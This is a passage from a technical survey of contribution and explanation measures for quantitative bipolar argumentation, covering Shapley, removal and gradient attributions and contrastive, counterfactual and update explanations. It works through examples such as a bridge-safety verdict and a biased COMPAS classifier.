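They test these measures against nine requirements. Several resemble directionality, or rule out effects of an argument's name or of unconnected parts of the graph. Two others matter more for the comparison with Kampik and colleagues:

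- Balanced Impact requires that adding an argument to a group increase the group's impact by exactly that argument's own impact.
- Impact Existence requires that some group of arguments have a non-zero impact whenever the target's strength is below 1.

Under the h-categoriser, the max-based rule and the card-based rule, the Shapley-based measure satisfies all nine requirements, and the revised removal measure fails only Balanced Impact. In one example graph under the h-categoriser, revised removal gives two arguments impacts of −0.174 and −0.026, which sum to −0.200, but a joint impact of −0.174. The Shapley-based measure gives them impacts of −0.235 and −0.041, which sum to their joint impact of −0.276.

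Balanced Impact isn't clearly desirable. Al Anaissy and colleagues point out that it excludes accrual, in which the combined force of several arguments differs from the sum of their separate forces. A reader would want to see that difference in the case of the two inspectors' reports.

Under the counting semantics, both measures fail the requirements on directionality and on unconnected parts of the graph, because the semantics scales all strengths by a factor that depends on the whole graph. An attack can even raise its target's strength, by 0.11 in one example.

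The Shapley-based measure satisfies all nine requirements, but this doesn't contradict the conflicts found by Kampik and colleagues, because none of the nine corresponds to counterfactuality or local faithfulness. Suppose two unattacked arguments attack the same target under the max-based rule. Together they lower its strength from 1 to 0.5, and each has a Shapley-based impact of −0.25. Deleting either one alone would change nothing, so counterfactuality would fail. Impact Existence is also easier to satisfy than contribution existence, because the impact of a group can satisfy it. The revised removal measure gives each of the two attackers an impact of 0 but gives the pair −0.5, which is enough to satisfy Impact Existence in this example.

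### Graphs with cycles

Kampik and colleagues leave graphs with cycles to future work, but their definitions still make sense on some of them. Suppose a and b attack each other under DF-QuAD and both have base scores of 0.5. The strengths settle at 1/3 each. Deleting b would return a to 0.5, so b's removal-based contribution to a is −0.167. For the gradient, we can solve the two equations for a's final strength:

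σ(a) = τ(a) · (1 − τ(b)) / (1 − τ(a) · τ(b))

The derivative with respect to τ(b) is about −0.444, so in this case we can compute the gradient even though we can't calculate the strengths one argument at a time.

The requirements need changes for cyclic graphs. If an argument with a base score of 0.5 attacks itself under DF-QuAD, its strength settles at 1/3. Because its strength differs from its base score, contribution existence requires another argument to have a non-zero contribution, but the graph has no other argument. No contribution function, including the Shapley value, can therefore satisfy the requirement on this graph. The proofs for the acyclic case also don't carry over unchanged, because several rely on putting the arguments in order.

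Al Anaissy and colleagues allow cycles from the start, and most of their proofs cover cyclic graphs. They let an argument have an impact on itself, which avoids the problem of the self-attacker. Under the h-categoriser, a lone self-attacker has a strength of 0.618. Delobelle and Villata's original measure gives it an impact of 0 on itself, while the revised measure gives −0.382, which is all the strength it loses.

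The Shapley-based measure sums over infinitely many paths, because a path can go round the cycle any number of times. Going round once contributes −0.382, going round twice contributes +0.146, and the terms keep shrinking, giving a total of about −0.276. More generally, the sum converges if no attack helps its target and every argument keeps some strength, because the shares of the attacks on each argument then add up to less than 1. For the self-attacker, however, the measure accounts for only about 72 per cent of the loss, although nothing else in the graph could have caused the rest.

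## Should credit go to arguments, to links or to groups?

The two Shapley-based measures above differ in what they credit. Kampik and colleagues credit whole arguments, while Al Anaissy and colleagues start from the attacks between arguments. The difference matters when an argument reaches the topic by several paths, because a single score for the argument combines its effects along all of them.

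Removing the second girder alarm from the monitoring-system graph leaves the claim that the bridge is safe (base score 0.5) with one supporter, the reading that the deck's movement is normal, and one attacker, the remaining alarm, which shows damage. The reading and the alarm both have a base score of 0 and get their strength from the argument that the monitoring system works properly (base score 0.5). Under DF-QuAD, each rises to 0.5 and they cancel out, so the claim stays at 0.5.

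The monitoring system supports both the reading and the alarm, which push the claim in opposite directions. The claim would end at 0.75 if the system supported only the reading and at 0.25 if it supported only the alarm. With both links in place, the effects cancel, and the system's contribution is 0 by removal, by the Shapley value and by the gradient. A reader could easily take that 0 to mean that the system has no bearing on the verdict.

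Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *Explaining Arguments' Strength*, give a similar example about a film. A review raises the film's rating by supporting points about a famous actor and an influential director, but also lowers it by attacking the film's genre, another point in the film's favour. The review's overall score is positive and doesn't show this harm.

### Dividing a loss among the attacks

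Amgoud, Ben-Naim and Vesic (2017), in *Measuring the Intensity of Attacks in Argumentation Graphs with Shapley Value*, appear to have been the first to ask how much each attack contributes to its target's loss of strength. Their graphs contain only attacks, and an argument's loss is its base score minus its final strength. Their contribution measures give each attack a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers for all the attacks on an argument must add up to its loss.

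Two further requirements determine the numbers. Symmetry requires two attacks on the same target to get equal numbers if they would make the same difference when added to every set of the target's other attacks. Coherence requires an attack to get the same number under two semantics if it makes the same differences under both. Amgoud and colleagues prove that only the Shapley value, with the attacks on one argument as the players, meets both requirements.

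Their proof doesn't use the classical axiom about the sum of two games, which they say makes no sense in argumentation. H. Peyton Young had already characterized the Shapley value without that axiom in 1985. Their proof seems a better defence of the Shapley value than the usual one, since it is hard to say what the sum of two verdicts would mean.

In one of their examples, the target has three attackers. Nothing attacks the first two, but the third and a fourth argument attack each other. Under one of Dung's original rules, either of the first two defeats the target completely, while the third alone would only halve its strength. The first two attacks each get 5/12 of the loss, and the third gets 1/6 because it makes a difference only when it is added before the other two.

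An attack's share of the loss doesn't always reflect the attacker's strength. In another example, two attackers both have strength 0.3, but one attack accounts for the whole loss of 0.7 and the other for none of it. Cutting the first attack would fully restore the target, while cutting the second would change nothing. Amgoud and colleagues report that equally strong attackers can get unequal shares under the h-categoriser too. This can only happen in graphs with cycles. In an acyclic graph, cutting an attack on the target doesn't change the other attackers' strengths, so under the h-categoriser equally strong attackers get equal shares and stronger ones get more.

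One suggested use of the shares is to help a debater decide which opposing argument to counter. They are less suited to explaining a verdict, though, because the method gives no credit to anything more than one step from the topic. In the original bridge example, it would assign the whole fall of 0.375 to the crack report's attack and nothing to the sensor log's support for the report.

### Scoring every link

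Yin and colleagues extend the idea to every attack and support in the graph, however far from the topic. They keep all the arguments and their base scores and treat the links as the players, so a link's score comes from the same Shapley formula as before, with sets of links in place of sets of arguments. The scores therefore add up to the change in the topic's strength. For the graph with the reading and the alarm, they are:

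| Link | Score |
|---|---|
| The system supports the reading | +0.125 |
| The reading supports the claim | +0.125 |
| The system supports the alarm | −0.125 |
| The alarm attacks the claim | −0.125 |

The path through the reading raises the claim's strength by 0.25. Neither of its two links has any effect without the other, so each gets half the credit, +0.125. The path through the alarm lowers the claim's strength by 0.25, so each of its links gets −0.125 for the same reason. The monitoring system's single score of zero is therefore replaced by +0.125 for its link to the reading and −0.125 for its link to the alarm.

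Link scores also have more predictable signs. A link's direction of influence is fixed if the link points at the topic or if only one path leads from the argument at its head to the topic. As with arguments that have a single path, the number of attacks on the way to the topic, here including the link itself, determines the sign. Cutting such a link never raises the topic's strength if the link's score is positive and never lowers it if the score is negative, and changing the base score of the argument at the link's tail never reverses the sign. Yin and colleagues prove these results for every semantics in which attacks never strengthen their targets and supports never weaken them.

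The monitoring system has two paths to the claim, but each of its links has only one path onward. Each link therefore has a fixed direction, even though the argument does not. This is no longer guaranteed when several paths lead onward from a link's head. The link's score can then differ in sign from the effect of cutting it, just as an argument's score can.

In many debates, however, link scores add no new information. If every argument except the topic has exactly one outgoing link, as when each argument replies to one other, cutting that link has the same effect on the topic as deleting the argument. The two games are then identical, and each link's score equals the Shapley-based contribution of the argument it comes from. In the original bridge example, the log's support gets −0.0625 and the report's attack gets −0.3125, the same values as the log and the report.

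This applies to their first case study, which returns to the graph of 48 arguments about a possibly fraudulent transaction. The graph is a tree with 47 links, and its topic's strength falls from 0.5 to about 0.254. The link from the topic's one direct supporter scores +0.255, and the link from its one direct attacker scores −0.456. These scores are also the two arguments' Shapley values, and they are much easier to reconcile with the verdict than the gradients, which were +0.499 for the supporter and about −0.008 for the attacker. Yin and colleagues again say that the negative scores outweigh the positive ones, which this time explains the low verdict because the scores sum to the fall.

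In the second case study, Yin and colleagues asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for arguments about the claim that children easily learn a foreign language well, and for its confidence in each. The first argument says that children lack the cognitive maturity (0.6), the second that young brains are more adaptable (0.9), and the third that children immersed in a language acquire it better (0.7). The second supports both the claim and the third argument, while the first attacks both, so the graph is not a tree. Under quadratic energy, which the study uses here, the claim ends at about 0.756 if it starts at 0.5. Removing the second argument's direct support for the claim would lower that to 0.508, but removing its support for the third argument would lower it only to 0.699. A single score for the second argument would not show that its effect on the claim comes mostly from its direct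 support.

Computing exact scores for the 47 links of the fraud graph by the general method would take about 140 trillion verdicts, or four and a half years at a million verdicts a second. Yin and colleagues instead drew 1,000 random sets for each link. In their tests on random graphs, the estimates settled within a few hundred samples. Their algorithm samples separately for each link, which takes about 94,000 verdicts here, and the estimates may not sum exactly to the fall. Sampling whole orders of links would give each link the same number of samples with about half as many verdicts, and the estimates would sum exactly to the fall.

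Gradients can also be computed for links, but only if the links have adjustable weights. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) uses these gradients to find weight changes that would bring a verdict to a desired value.

### Crediting a group

A larger unit is sometimes better than a smaller one. In *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles*, Naudot, Brännström and colleagues define a group version of each of the four contribution functions:

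- Removal deletes the whole group and compares the verdicts.
- Intrinsic removal first cuts the links that lead into the group from outside but keeps those between its members.
- The Shapley version treats the group as one player and every other argument as a player of its own.
- The gradient version takes the largest gradient of any member, which shows how fast the topic can rise if we adjust one member's base score.

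For a group with one member, each version gives the same number as the original function. The requirements carry over too, and some new ones concern how groups relate to one another. Consistency requires that if two groups both push the topic up, or both push it down, their union not push it the other way. Monotonicity requires that adding arguments to a group never lower its contribution. Symmetry requires that if the topic's attackers and supporters have exactly matching strengths, the group of all of them get 0. The results for the same five semantics as before are:

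| Requirement | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley value | Largest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some group gets a non-zero number if the topic has moved | All five | All five | All five | Quadratic energy, Euler-based |
| The numbers sum to the move however we divide the arguments into groups | None | None | None | None |
| The numbers sum to the move for at least one division | All five | All five | All five | None |
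| Directionality | All five | All five | All five | All five |
| Counterfactuality, both forms | All five | None | None | None |
| Consistency | None | None | None | All five |
| Monotonicity | None | None | None | All five |
| Symmetry | All five | None | None | Quadratic energy |

Removal no longer misses an effect entirely, because we can always delete everything that leads to the topic, which returns the topic to its base score. The same deletion satisfies the third requirement in the table, so that requirement is almost trivial to meet, as Naudot and colleagues point out.

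The Shapley version's failure to meet the second requirement is more surprising. Suppose three inspectors' reports, all of strength 1, attack a claim with a base score of 0.5 under DF-QuAD. If the first two reports form a group, the game has two players and the group gets −0.25. But to score the third report, the function treats all three reports as separate players, and the third gets −0.167. Because the two values come from different games, they sum to −0.417 instead of the total change of −0.5. Naudot and colleagues also define a version that fixes in advance how all the arguments are grouped. It gives −0.25 to the pair and −0.25 to the third report, and its values always sum to the total change.

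The largest gradient is the only function that satisfies consistency and monotonicity, but this is a weak reason to prefer it. The largest number in a list can't decrease when we add another number, and it can't be positive if none of the numbers is positive. The function satisfies both requirements because it ignores how members of a group affect each other.

When removal violates consistency, the violation can reveal something important. Suppose a report of damage to the foundations (base score 0.5) attacks the claim that the bridge is safe (also 0.5). Two minor points (base score 0.2 each) support the claim: the bearings are new, and the bolts have been replaced. Two engineering surveys, each of strength 1, refute the report of damage. The first also refutes the point about the bearings, and the second the point about the bolts.

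Under DF-QuAD, the claim stays at 0.5. Deleting either survey restores one of the minor points and raises the claim to 0.6, so each survey contributes −0.1. Deleting both also restores the foundation damage and lowers the claim to 0.43, so together the surveys contribute +0.07. An editor who deleted both because each seemed to hurt the claim would weaken it. Naudot and colleagues found graphs with such reversals for removal, intrinsic removal and the Shapley version under all five semantics.

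Their main application is a recommender for scientific papers, which turns sentences from a review into scores for aspects such as novelty and impact, and then turns these into a recommendation to accept or reject. (They offer it as an illustration and advise against using it as it stands.) The recommendation starts at 0.5, with novelty and appropriateness as supporters and impact and comparison with earlier work as attackers. It ends at 0.495. Novelty and impact are fairly subjective, so a senior reviewer might want to know what they do as a group:

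| Contributor | Removal | Shapley value | Largest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.120 | +0.210 | +0.200 |
| Impact | −0.075 | −0.163 | −0.150 |
| Novelty and impact together | +0.045 | +0.048 | +0.200 |

Without the two subjective aspects, novelty and impact, the recommendation would drop to 0.45, which makes the rest of the review look somewhat more negative than its total. But readers could already calculate this drop from the individual scores, since 0.120 − 0.075 is 0.045. Novelty and impact are on opposite sides, and with a base score of 0.5 the two sides don't affect each other under DF-QuAD. The two supporters, novelty and appropriateness, would have made a better example. The published gradients imply that both have a strength of 0.6. Removing either one would lower the recommendation by 0.12, but removing both would lower it by 0.42.

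### Measuring interaction

The difference between 0.42 and 0.24 is a measure of interaction. If C is the removal-based contribution, the interaction between two arguments x and y is

G(x, y) = C({x, y}) − C(x) − C(y)

For the two redundant crack reports discussed earlier, deleting both gives −0.5 but deleting either alone gives 0, so the gap is −0.5. It has the same sign as the joint effect because each report can replace the other. For the sensor log and the crack report in the original example, the gap is −0.375 + 0.375 + 0.125 = +0.125. Its sign is opposite to that of the joint effect because the log needs the report, so single deletions count the log's effect twice. The sign of the gap therefore distinguishes substitutes from arguments that depend on each other, which two separate contributions can't do.

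Testing pairs can miss redundancy among three or more arguments. With three crack reports of strength 1, deleting any two leaves the claim at 0, so every pair has a gap of 0. Only deleting all three reveals that together they lower the claim by 0.5. Detecting redundancy among k arguments requires testing groups of k. Forty arguments have 780 pairs and about 760,000 groups of up to five members, which a computer can check in about a second at the rate assumed earlier, but they have about a trillion groups in all. If one speaker has filed the same point in ten versions, a search that stops at groups of five will miss the redundancy.

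An alternative is to average the gap over partial debates, as the Shapley value averages single effects. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed this interaction index for cooperative games in 1999. It would give each pair among the three reports an interaction of −0.25 (with signs as above), because half the weight falls on cases where the third report is absent and the other two are substitutes. The index detects redundancy of any order even though it is computed only for pairs. Calculating it exactly takes as many verdicts as the Shapley value, so sampling would help here too.

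### Crediting a speaker

People who follow a debate often want to know which participant influenced the verdict. *Assessing the Impact of Agents in Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Himeur, Yun, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2021) assesses each participant's influence by combining the impacts of their individual arguments.

How such a method combines contributions matters, because adding removal-based ones would go wrong in the cases above. A speaker who filed both redundant crack reports would get a total of 0, although the claim would be at 0.5 without that speaker. An engineer who carried out both surveys would get −0.2, although the surveys together raised the claim by 0.07. Deleting all of a speaker's arguments at once avoids both mistakes. If the aim is to divide the change among all the speakers, the version of the Shapley value with a fixed division can do so by treating each speaker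 as one player. Naudot and colleagues give the arguments of a single agent as an example of a group worth evaluating jointly.

Treating speakers as players also removes the reward for filing the same report twice, since both copies belong to one player. But it gives speakers a reason to recruit allies. If one inspector's colleague signs the second copy, the colleague counts as a separate player, and the other inspector's share shrinks again. The graph can't show that the colleague is not an independent source.

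Some speakers contribute only a link between existing arguments. Suppose the crack report and the sensor log are both on record, and an engineer points out that a crack would cause the unusual readings. Under DF-QuAD, adding this link lowers the claim's strength from 0.25 to 0.125, but a method that credits speakers only for their arguments would give the engineer nothing. To handle such cases, a speaker's group would have to contain links as well as arguments. The definition of the Shapley value allows this, though none of the work above does it.

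### Choosing the unit

One way to choose is to ask what might have to be withdrawn. If the inspector looked at the wrong bridge, the whole crack report must be withdrawn, and the relevant number is its contribution as an argument. If the crack is real but only in the paint, the report is still true but its attack on the claim that the bridge is safe fails, so the relevant number is the link's score. The two scores are the same when the report has only this link, but they differ when it also supports, say, a request to repaint the girder, and that request affects the verdict too. If one faulty instrument produced several readings, they should form a group because they would all be withdrawn together.

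The last case is the hardest in practice because someone has to know about the shared instrument before running the calculation. A large interaction between two arguments is a reason to look for a common source, but independent witnesses who agree produce the same numbers.

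## Which arguments decide between two verdicts?

Suppose the authority keeps the bridge open only if the claim that it is safe has a strength of at least 0.2. In the original example under DF-QuAD, the claim ends at 0.125, so the bridge closes. Deleting the sensor log would raise the claim to 0.25 and keep the bridge open. The log therefore decides the outcome, although its Shapley-based contribution is only −0.0625, a sixth of the claim's total fall in strength.

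Each of the two inspectors' reports of strength 1 has a Shapley-based contribution of −0.25, four times the log's, but neither decides the verdict by itself, because the other is enough to keep the claim at 0.

An argument is decisive if deleting it would move the verdict across the threshold, which can be read directly from its removal-based contribution. The claim's strength is 0.075 below the threshold of 0.2, so an argument is decisive here if its removal-based contribution is −0.075 or lower. The log (−0.125) and the crack report (−0.375) both meet this condition. The same test with Shapley values would wrongly classify the log as not decisive.

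An argument can be decisive without being important. If the line between the verdicts were at 0.13, an argument that lowered the claim's score by 0.005 would be decisive too. In a close debate, almost every argument against the losing claim can be decisive, while in a lopsided one perhaps none is.

Deletion is also more drastic than necessary, because an engineer who wants the bridge kept open doesn't have to show that the log is worthless. The claim falls by 0.25 for each unit of the log's base score, so lowering that score from 0.5 to 0.2 is enough to raise the claim to 0.2.

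### Why this claim and not that one?

Many decisions have no fixed threshold. A doctor choosing a treatment or a classifier choosing a label picks the option with the highest score, and people then ask why it was chosen over a particular alternative. Yin and colleagues address this question in their 2026 paper on contrastive explanations. A contrastive attribution gives each argument a number for its effect on the gap between two claims' scores, which is positive if the argument favours the first claim over the second.

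Their opening example classifies an animal. Two observations, that it has stripes and that it eats plants, both support "zebra". Eating plants also supports "horse", but stripes attack it. With all base scores at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives the zebra 0.875 and the horse 0.5. The removal-based contributions are:

| Observation | To "zebra" | To "horse" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | +0.125 | −0.25 | +0.375 |
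| Eats plants | +0.125 | +0.25 | −0.125 |

The two observations contributed equally to the zebra's score, so an ordinary attribution can't distinguish them. The differences single out the stripes, as Yin and colleagues say a good answer should, since horses eat plants too. But the difference for eating plants isn't 0, because the zebra already has another supporter and so gains less from this observation than the horse does. Without it, the zebra would lead by 0.5 instead of 0.375.

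Subtraction is the obvious way to combine the two attributions, and Yin and colleagues prove that it is the only way under certain conditions. They consider rules that compute the contrastive number from an argument's two ordinary contributions and nothing else. Three conditions matter for the proof:

- Antisymmetry: swapping the two claims flips the sign.
- Calibration: if the argument contributes nothing to the second claim, the contrastive number equals its contribution to the first.
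- Additivity: for any third claim, the number for the first claim over the second equals the number for the first over the third plus the number for the third over the second.

The proof adds an argument z to the graph without linking it to anything. Nothing contributes to z, and adding it leaves every other contribution unchanged. Both facts hold for removal, the gradient and the Shapley value under all semantics of the two-step type. By additivity, an argument's number for claim a over claim b is its number for a over z plus its number for z over b. The first number is its contribution to a, by calibration. The second is the negative of its contribution to b, by antisymmetry and calibration. The sum is therefore its contribution to a minus its contribution to b.

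Of the three conditions, additivity narrows the choice of rule the most. If u and v are the two contributions, the rule (u − v) · (1 + |uv|) satisfies the other two conditions. It also has two more properties on Yin and colleagues' list, since it gives 0 when the contributions are equal and a positive number when the first is larger. Additivity rules it out. This is reasonable because, when three treatments are compared, the three pairwise explanations should be consistent with one another.

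The theorem doesn't specify which attribution to subtract, and the choice involves the familiar trade-offs. The removal-based version always correctly gives the effect of deleting an argument on the gap, while the gradient-based version gives the effect of a small change in a base score. In one of the paper's four-argument graphs, both the gradient and the Shapley value give an argument +0.125, as if it widened the gap, but deleting it would widen the gap from 0.344 to 0.375.

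We can also use the unlinked argument z to express a threshold as a contrast. If we give z a base score of 0.2, its score stays at 0.2, which becomes the threshold for the bridge claim. More generally, an argument decides between two claims if its removal-based contrastive contribution is larger than the winning claim's lead.

### Choosing a treatment

Their main illustration has five symptoms and test results, three diagnoses and three treatments. They describe it as simplified and not clinically validated. Each diagnosis supports its own treatment and attacks the other two, and the treatments attack each other. All base scores are 0.5. Under quadratic energy, antiviral therapy ends at 0.3564, antibiotic therapy at 0.2368 and a bronchodilator at 0.1479.

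In the Shapley-based contrast between the antiviral and the antibiotic, viral pneumonia has the largest positive number and bacterial pneumonia the largest negative one. Among the five symptoms and test results, the positive PCR test has the largest positive number because it supports viral pneumonia and attacks the other diagnoses. Asthma counts against both treatments, so its number is clearly negative in each separate attribution but almost 0 in the contrast. A raised white blood cell count hardly affects the antiviral but helps the antibiotic, so it has the largest negative number of the five in the contrast.

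The numbers for everything except the two treatments sum to 0.1123, slightly less than the lead of 0.1196. The rest comes from the treatments' attacks on each other, which don't quite cancel. Keeping both treatments in every partial debate and attributing the lead itself would avoid this leftover, but the result would no longer depend only on two separate attributions, so the theorem wouldn't cover it.

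None of these numbers shows whether the PCR test was decisive, but we can work that out from the published strengths. Without the test, viral pneumonia drops from 0.75 to 0.6, bacterial pneumonia rises from 0.6 to 0.75 and asthma rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The antibiotic then scores higher, by about 0.32 to 0.22. So the recommendation depends on this one test, which a patient might well want to know before starting treatment.

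### A classifier with a planted bias

The second test is closer to an experiment. Yin and colleagues took 5,278 African-American and Caucasian defendants from a dataset about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. They planted a bias by relabelling 70 per cent of the African-American defendants in the Low risk category as Medium and about 70 per cent of those in Medium as High. They then trained a small neural network on this data, with eight inputs including race, and translated it into a QBAF whose arguments are the network's neurons.

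For one African-American defendant whom the network rated Medium, changing only the race input would change the rating to Low. Yet the gradient of the Medium score with respect to race was −0.0175, the smallest of the eight in magnitude. In the contrast between Medium and Low, the gradient for race was 0.2764, the largest of the eight.

They repeated the comparison on 141 test cases. For each case they ranked the eight inputs by the size of their gradients, with 1 for the most important. Race had a mean rank of 5.16 in the ordinary attribution and 2.62 in the contrastive one.

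This is limited evidence that a contrast can reveal an influence that an attribution for the winning label hides. The experimenters selected the 141 cases by checking that changing race alone would turn Medium into Low, so race mattered in all of them. The test therefore can't show how often a contrast would make race look important where it isn't. The selection check had also already exposed the bias without any attribution. Finally, the test used one classifier, which was right only 65 per cent of the time, and one bias whose location the experimenters knew.

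Subtracting one attribution from the other also adds no information to the two. For the first defendant, the published numbers imply that race has a gradient of about −0.294 for the Low score, so a reader who looked at that losing label would have seen the large effect. Looking at both labels may therefore be enough in practice. Yin and colleagues haven't yet tested whether contrastive explanations help people, and they list user studies as future work.

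### Finding a change that would alter the verdict

A person who disagrees with a verdict may care more about what would change it than about what produced it. In 2024, Yin, Potyka and Toni introduced counterfactual explanations for this purpose, along with an algorithm, CE-QArg. In its strictest form, the problem is to find new base scores that give the topic exactly the desired final strength. The algorithm adjusts the base scores step by step, calculating which way and how far to move each one.

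There are usually many solutions. To bring the bridge claim from 0.125 to 0.2, we can lower the log's base score from 0.5 to 0.2, lower the report's to 0.2, or raise the claim's own to 0.8. We could also give the claim a base score of 0.2 and set every other base score to 0, but then the other arguments would have no effect on the result. So it matters which changes we allow and how we measure their size.

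*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a desired order among several topic arguments, such as "accept the loan" above "reject the loan", and a set of arguments whose base scores may change. A strength change explanation is any change to those scores that produces the desired order. Its size is the sum of the absolute changes. CE-QArg's problem is a special case in which the topic must tie with an unlinked argument whose base score is the desired strength.

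If the desired order has no ties, there is no smallest explanation, because any change that works can be made slightly smaller and still work. Kampik and colleagues therefore accept an explanation as approximately optimal if no other is smaller by more than a chosen margin.

For the bridge, each of the single changes above has a size of 0.3. Moving all three base scores by about 0.085 has a total size of only 0.254, so it counts as the better explanation when size is measured by the sum. But a committee would find it easier to argue about one score than about three small adjustments.

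No explanation exists if the current order is wrong and none of the changeable arguments has a path to any topic. Under the three main semantics, there is also no explanation if two topics in the wrong order have exactly the same attackers and supporters and we may not change their base scores. If we may change every base score and no topic has a path to another, an explanation always exists, because we can set the base scores of all the other arguments to 0 and then put the topics in any order.

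To search for explanations, Kampik and colleagues add up the amounts by which pairs of topics are in the wrong order. Their algorithm nudges each changeable base score, recomputes this total, and moves the scores in the direction that reduces it. It stops when the total reaches 0 or after 100 rounds. They tried it on random graphs arranged in layers, with every argument in one layer linked to every argument in the next and the topics in the last layer. The table gives the share of 100 graphs per structure, under DF-QuAD, for which it found the desired order:

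| Arguments per layer | Only first layer may change | Only middle layers may change | All may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 32, 16, 3 | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 8, 32, 16, 8 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 3 | 3% | 87% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 8 | 0% | 24% | 99% |

The last column is the easy case because the algorithm can change the topics' own scores. With 1,000 rounds, it also solved the one graph it had missed. The method almost always failed in the first column, which probably matters most to a loan applicant because the first layer would hold the facts about the applicant.

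They mention three possible reasons: no solution exists, the search needed more rounds, or it got stuck. Saturation seems to play a part, because each argument in the third layer has 32 or 64 arguments pointing at it, about half of them attackers. Under DF-QuAD, so many attackers have a joint force of almost 1, and so do the supporters. The two sides therefore nearly cancel, whatever the first layer contains, so small changes to that layer give the search almost no information.

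The algorithm succeeded every time on a further set of graphs built to guarantee a solution. But it searches only for the right order and doesn't try to keep the changes small. For the second structure in the table, successful searches in the middle layers changed scores by an average of 0.39 per argument. Two scores picked at random between 0 and 1 differ by only 0.33 on average, so it is hard to call the new scores a correction to the original debate.

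### Changing how much a link counts

Someone may accept every argument's base score and still object to how much one argument affects another. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* covers this case by giving each link a weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies the strength that an argument passes along that link. It then looks for weights that give the topic a desired strength.

We can tell in advance whether changing the weights can give the topic a particular strength. The topic is strongest when every support has weight 1 and every attack has weight 0. It is weakest when attacks on it have weight 1 and supports for it have weight 0, and its attackers are as strong as possible. To make them so, all other supports have weight 1 and all other attacks have weight 0. Every strength between these extremes is attainable because the topic's strength changes continuously with the weights.

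For the bridge, the range runs from 0.125, the present verdict, to 0.5, the claim's base score. Reweighting cannot raise the claim above its base score because nothing in the record supports the claim. To reach 0.2, we could lower either the weight of the report's attack from 1 to 0.8 or that of the log's support from 1 to 0.4.

The paper's opening example shows why it helps to check the range first. A user thinks a film rated 0.827 should be rated 0.3. The points about acting and themes, which support the rating, have strengths of only 0.168 and 0.125, and the complaint about the writing, which attacks the rating, has a strength of 0.02. Cutting the link from the acting lowers the rating only to 0.802. The published figures imply that no choice of weights can bring it below 0.77, so this user would have to contest the film's base score.

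Within the range, the search uses link attributions, which here are the rates at which the topic's strength changes with each link's weight. In the bridge example, they are −0.375 for the report's attack and −0.125 for the log's support. The algorithm changes each weight in proportion to its rate, so the attack's weight falls three times as fast as the support's. A single step of the right length lowers the attack's weight to about 0.82 and the support's to about 0.94, which puts the claim's strength at 0.2. In general, the rates change as the weights do, so the algorithm recomputes them after every step. It stops when the topic's strength is within 0.01 of the target. If 1,000 steps aren't enough, it restarts from different weights.

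The tests used random acyclic graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, under three semantics. The algorithm reached the target in every graph, almost always on the first attempt and never in more than four. The average time was below 1.5 seconds. It also succeeded every time on denser graphs shaped like neural networks, with up to 904 links, where the slowest group took 12.5 seconds on average.

The perfect score is partly due to the choice of target, which was always the midpoint of the attainable range. A solution therefore always existed, and the target was never near the edge of the range, where the search would have less room. Some graphs in the first set were also trivial. Given how the links were drawn, about one topic in seven would have had no attackers or supporters, so the target was the strength it already had. Still, these results are much better than those for strength change explanations,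 probably because one number is easier to reach than an order among up to eight topics, and because the algorithm could change every link, including those that point at the topic.

Anyone can use the method to reach any attainable verdict by changing the weights, but reaching that verdict doesn't show that the new weights are more accurate than the old ones. The method also doesn't determine which weights a person should be allowed to change.

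### What changed the verdict after an update?

Debates also change as people add arguments, withdraw them or revise their scores. In *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025) explain why such an update reverses the ranking of two claims. Their explanations are sets of arguments with no numbers attached.

In their example, a trader decides whether to buy or sell a commodity. For simplicity, the rule adds the strengths of supporters to an argument's base score and subtracts those of attackers, without keeping the result between 0 and 1. "Buy" has a base score of 1 and "sell" has a base score of 5. A market condition with a score of 1 supports "buy" and attacks "sell", so "sell" leads by 4 to 2.

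The update then does three things. The market condition's score rises to 2. A new objection to selling arrives, with a score of 3. A new background fact with a score of 1 attacks the market condition and supports the objection. Buying now leads by 2 to 0. To see which changes were responsible, we can make only some of them:

| Changes made | Buy | Sell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| Condition | 3 | 3 |
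| Objection | 2 | 1 |
| Fact | 1 | 5 |
| Condition and objection | 3 | 0 |
| Condition and fact | 2 | 4 |
| Objection and fact | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 0 |

A set of changes is a *sufficient* explanation if making only those changes would have altered the order. The condition and the objection are each sufficient.

A sufficient set is a *counterfactual* explanation if undoing it, while keeping the other changes, restores the old order. The objection qualifies because selling leads by 4 to 2 again without it. The condition does not qualify, because the objection and the fact would still produce a tie if it were removed.

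A *necessary* explanation is a sufficient set that shares a member with every other sufficient set and contains nothing superfluous. Here it consists of the condition and the objection. The change in order required at least one of them, but neither one in particular.

Kampik and colleagues prove that all minimal explanations are empty if the order stayed the same, and that a non-empty one exists if it changed. They treat everything that happens to one argument as a single change, so an explanation can't separate a new base score from a new link. Undoing part of an update can also create a cycle and leave the claims without final strengths, so they recommend leaving such combinations out.

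These definitions count a tie as a change of order, so the market condition is "sufficient" even though it only brings buying level with selling, at 3 each. Under the stricter informal description, the changes must produce the same order as the whole update did, so the objection is sufficient but the market condition isn't. A trader who buys only when buying is ahead needs the stricter reading.

The method also works for a single claim with a threshold, again by adding an unlinked argument at the threshold. Suppose the claim about the bridge first stood alone at 0.5, and the crack report and the sensor log were then added together. The report alone would have lowered the claim to 0.25, still above the threshold of 0.2, and the log alone would not have changed it. The pair is therefore the only sufficient explanation, the only counterfactual one and the only necessary one.

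Yet undoing either addition would have kept the bridge open. Neither is a counterfactual explanation by itself, because such an explanation must also be sufficient. Kampik and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which reversing one new attack would restore the old order, but the attack changes that order only in combination with another change. Their definition suits someone who wants a full explanation of the change. An engineer who wants to contest the closure should also test deleting each argument separately, which shows that refuting either the report or the log is enough.

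## What can an auditor learn when the verdict is computed from the graph?

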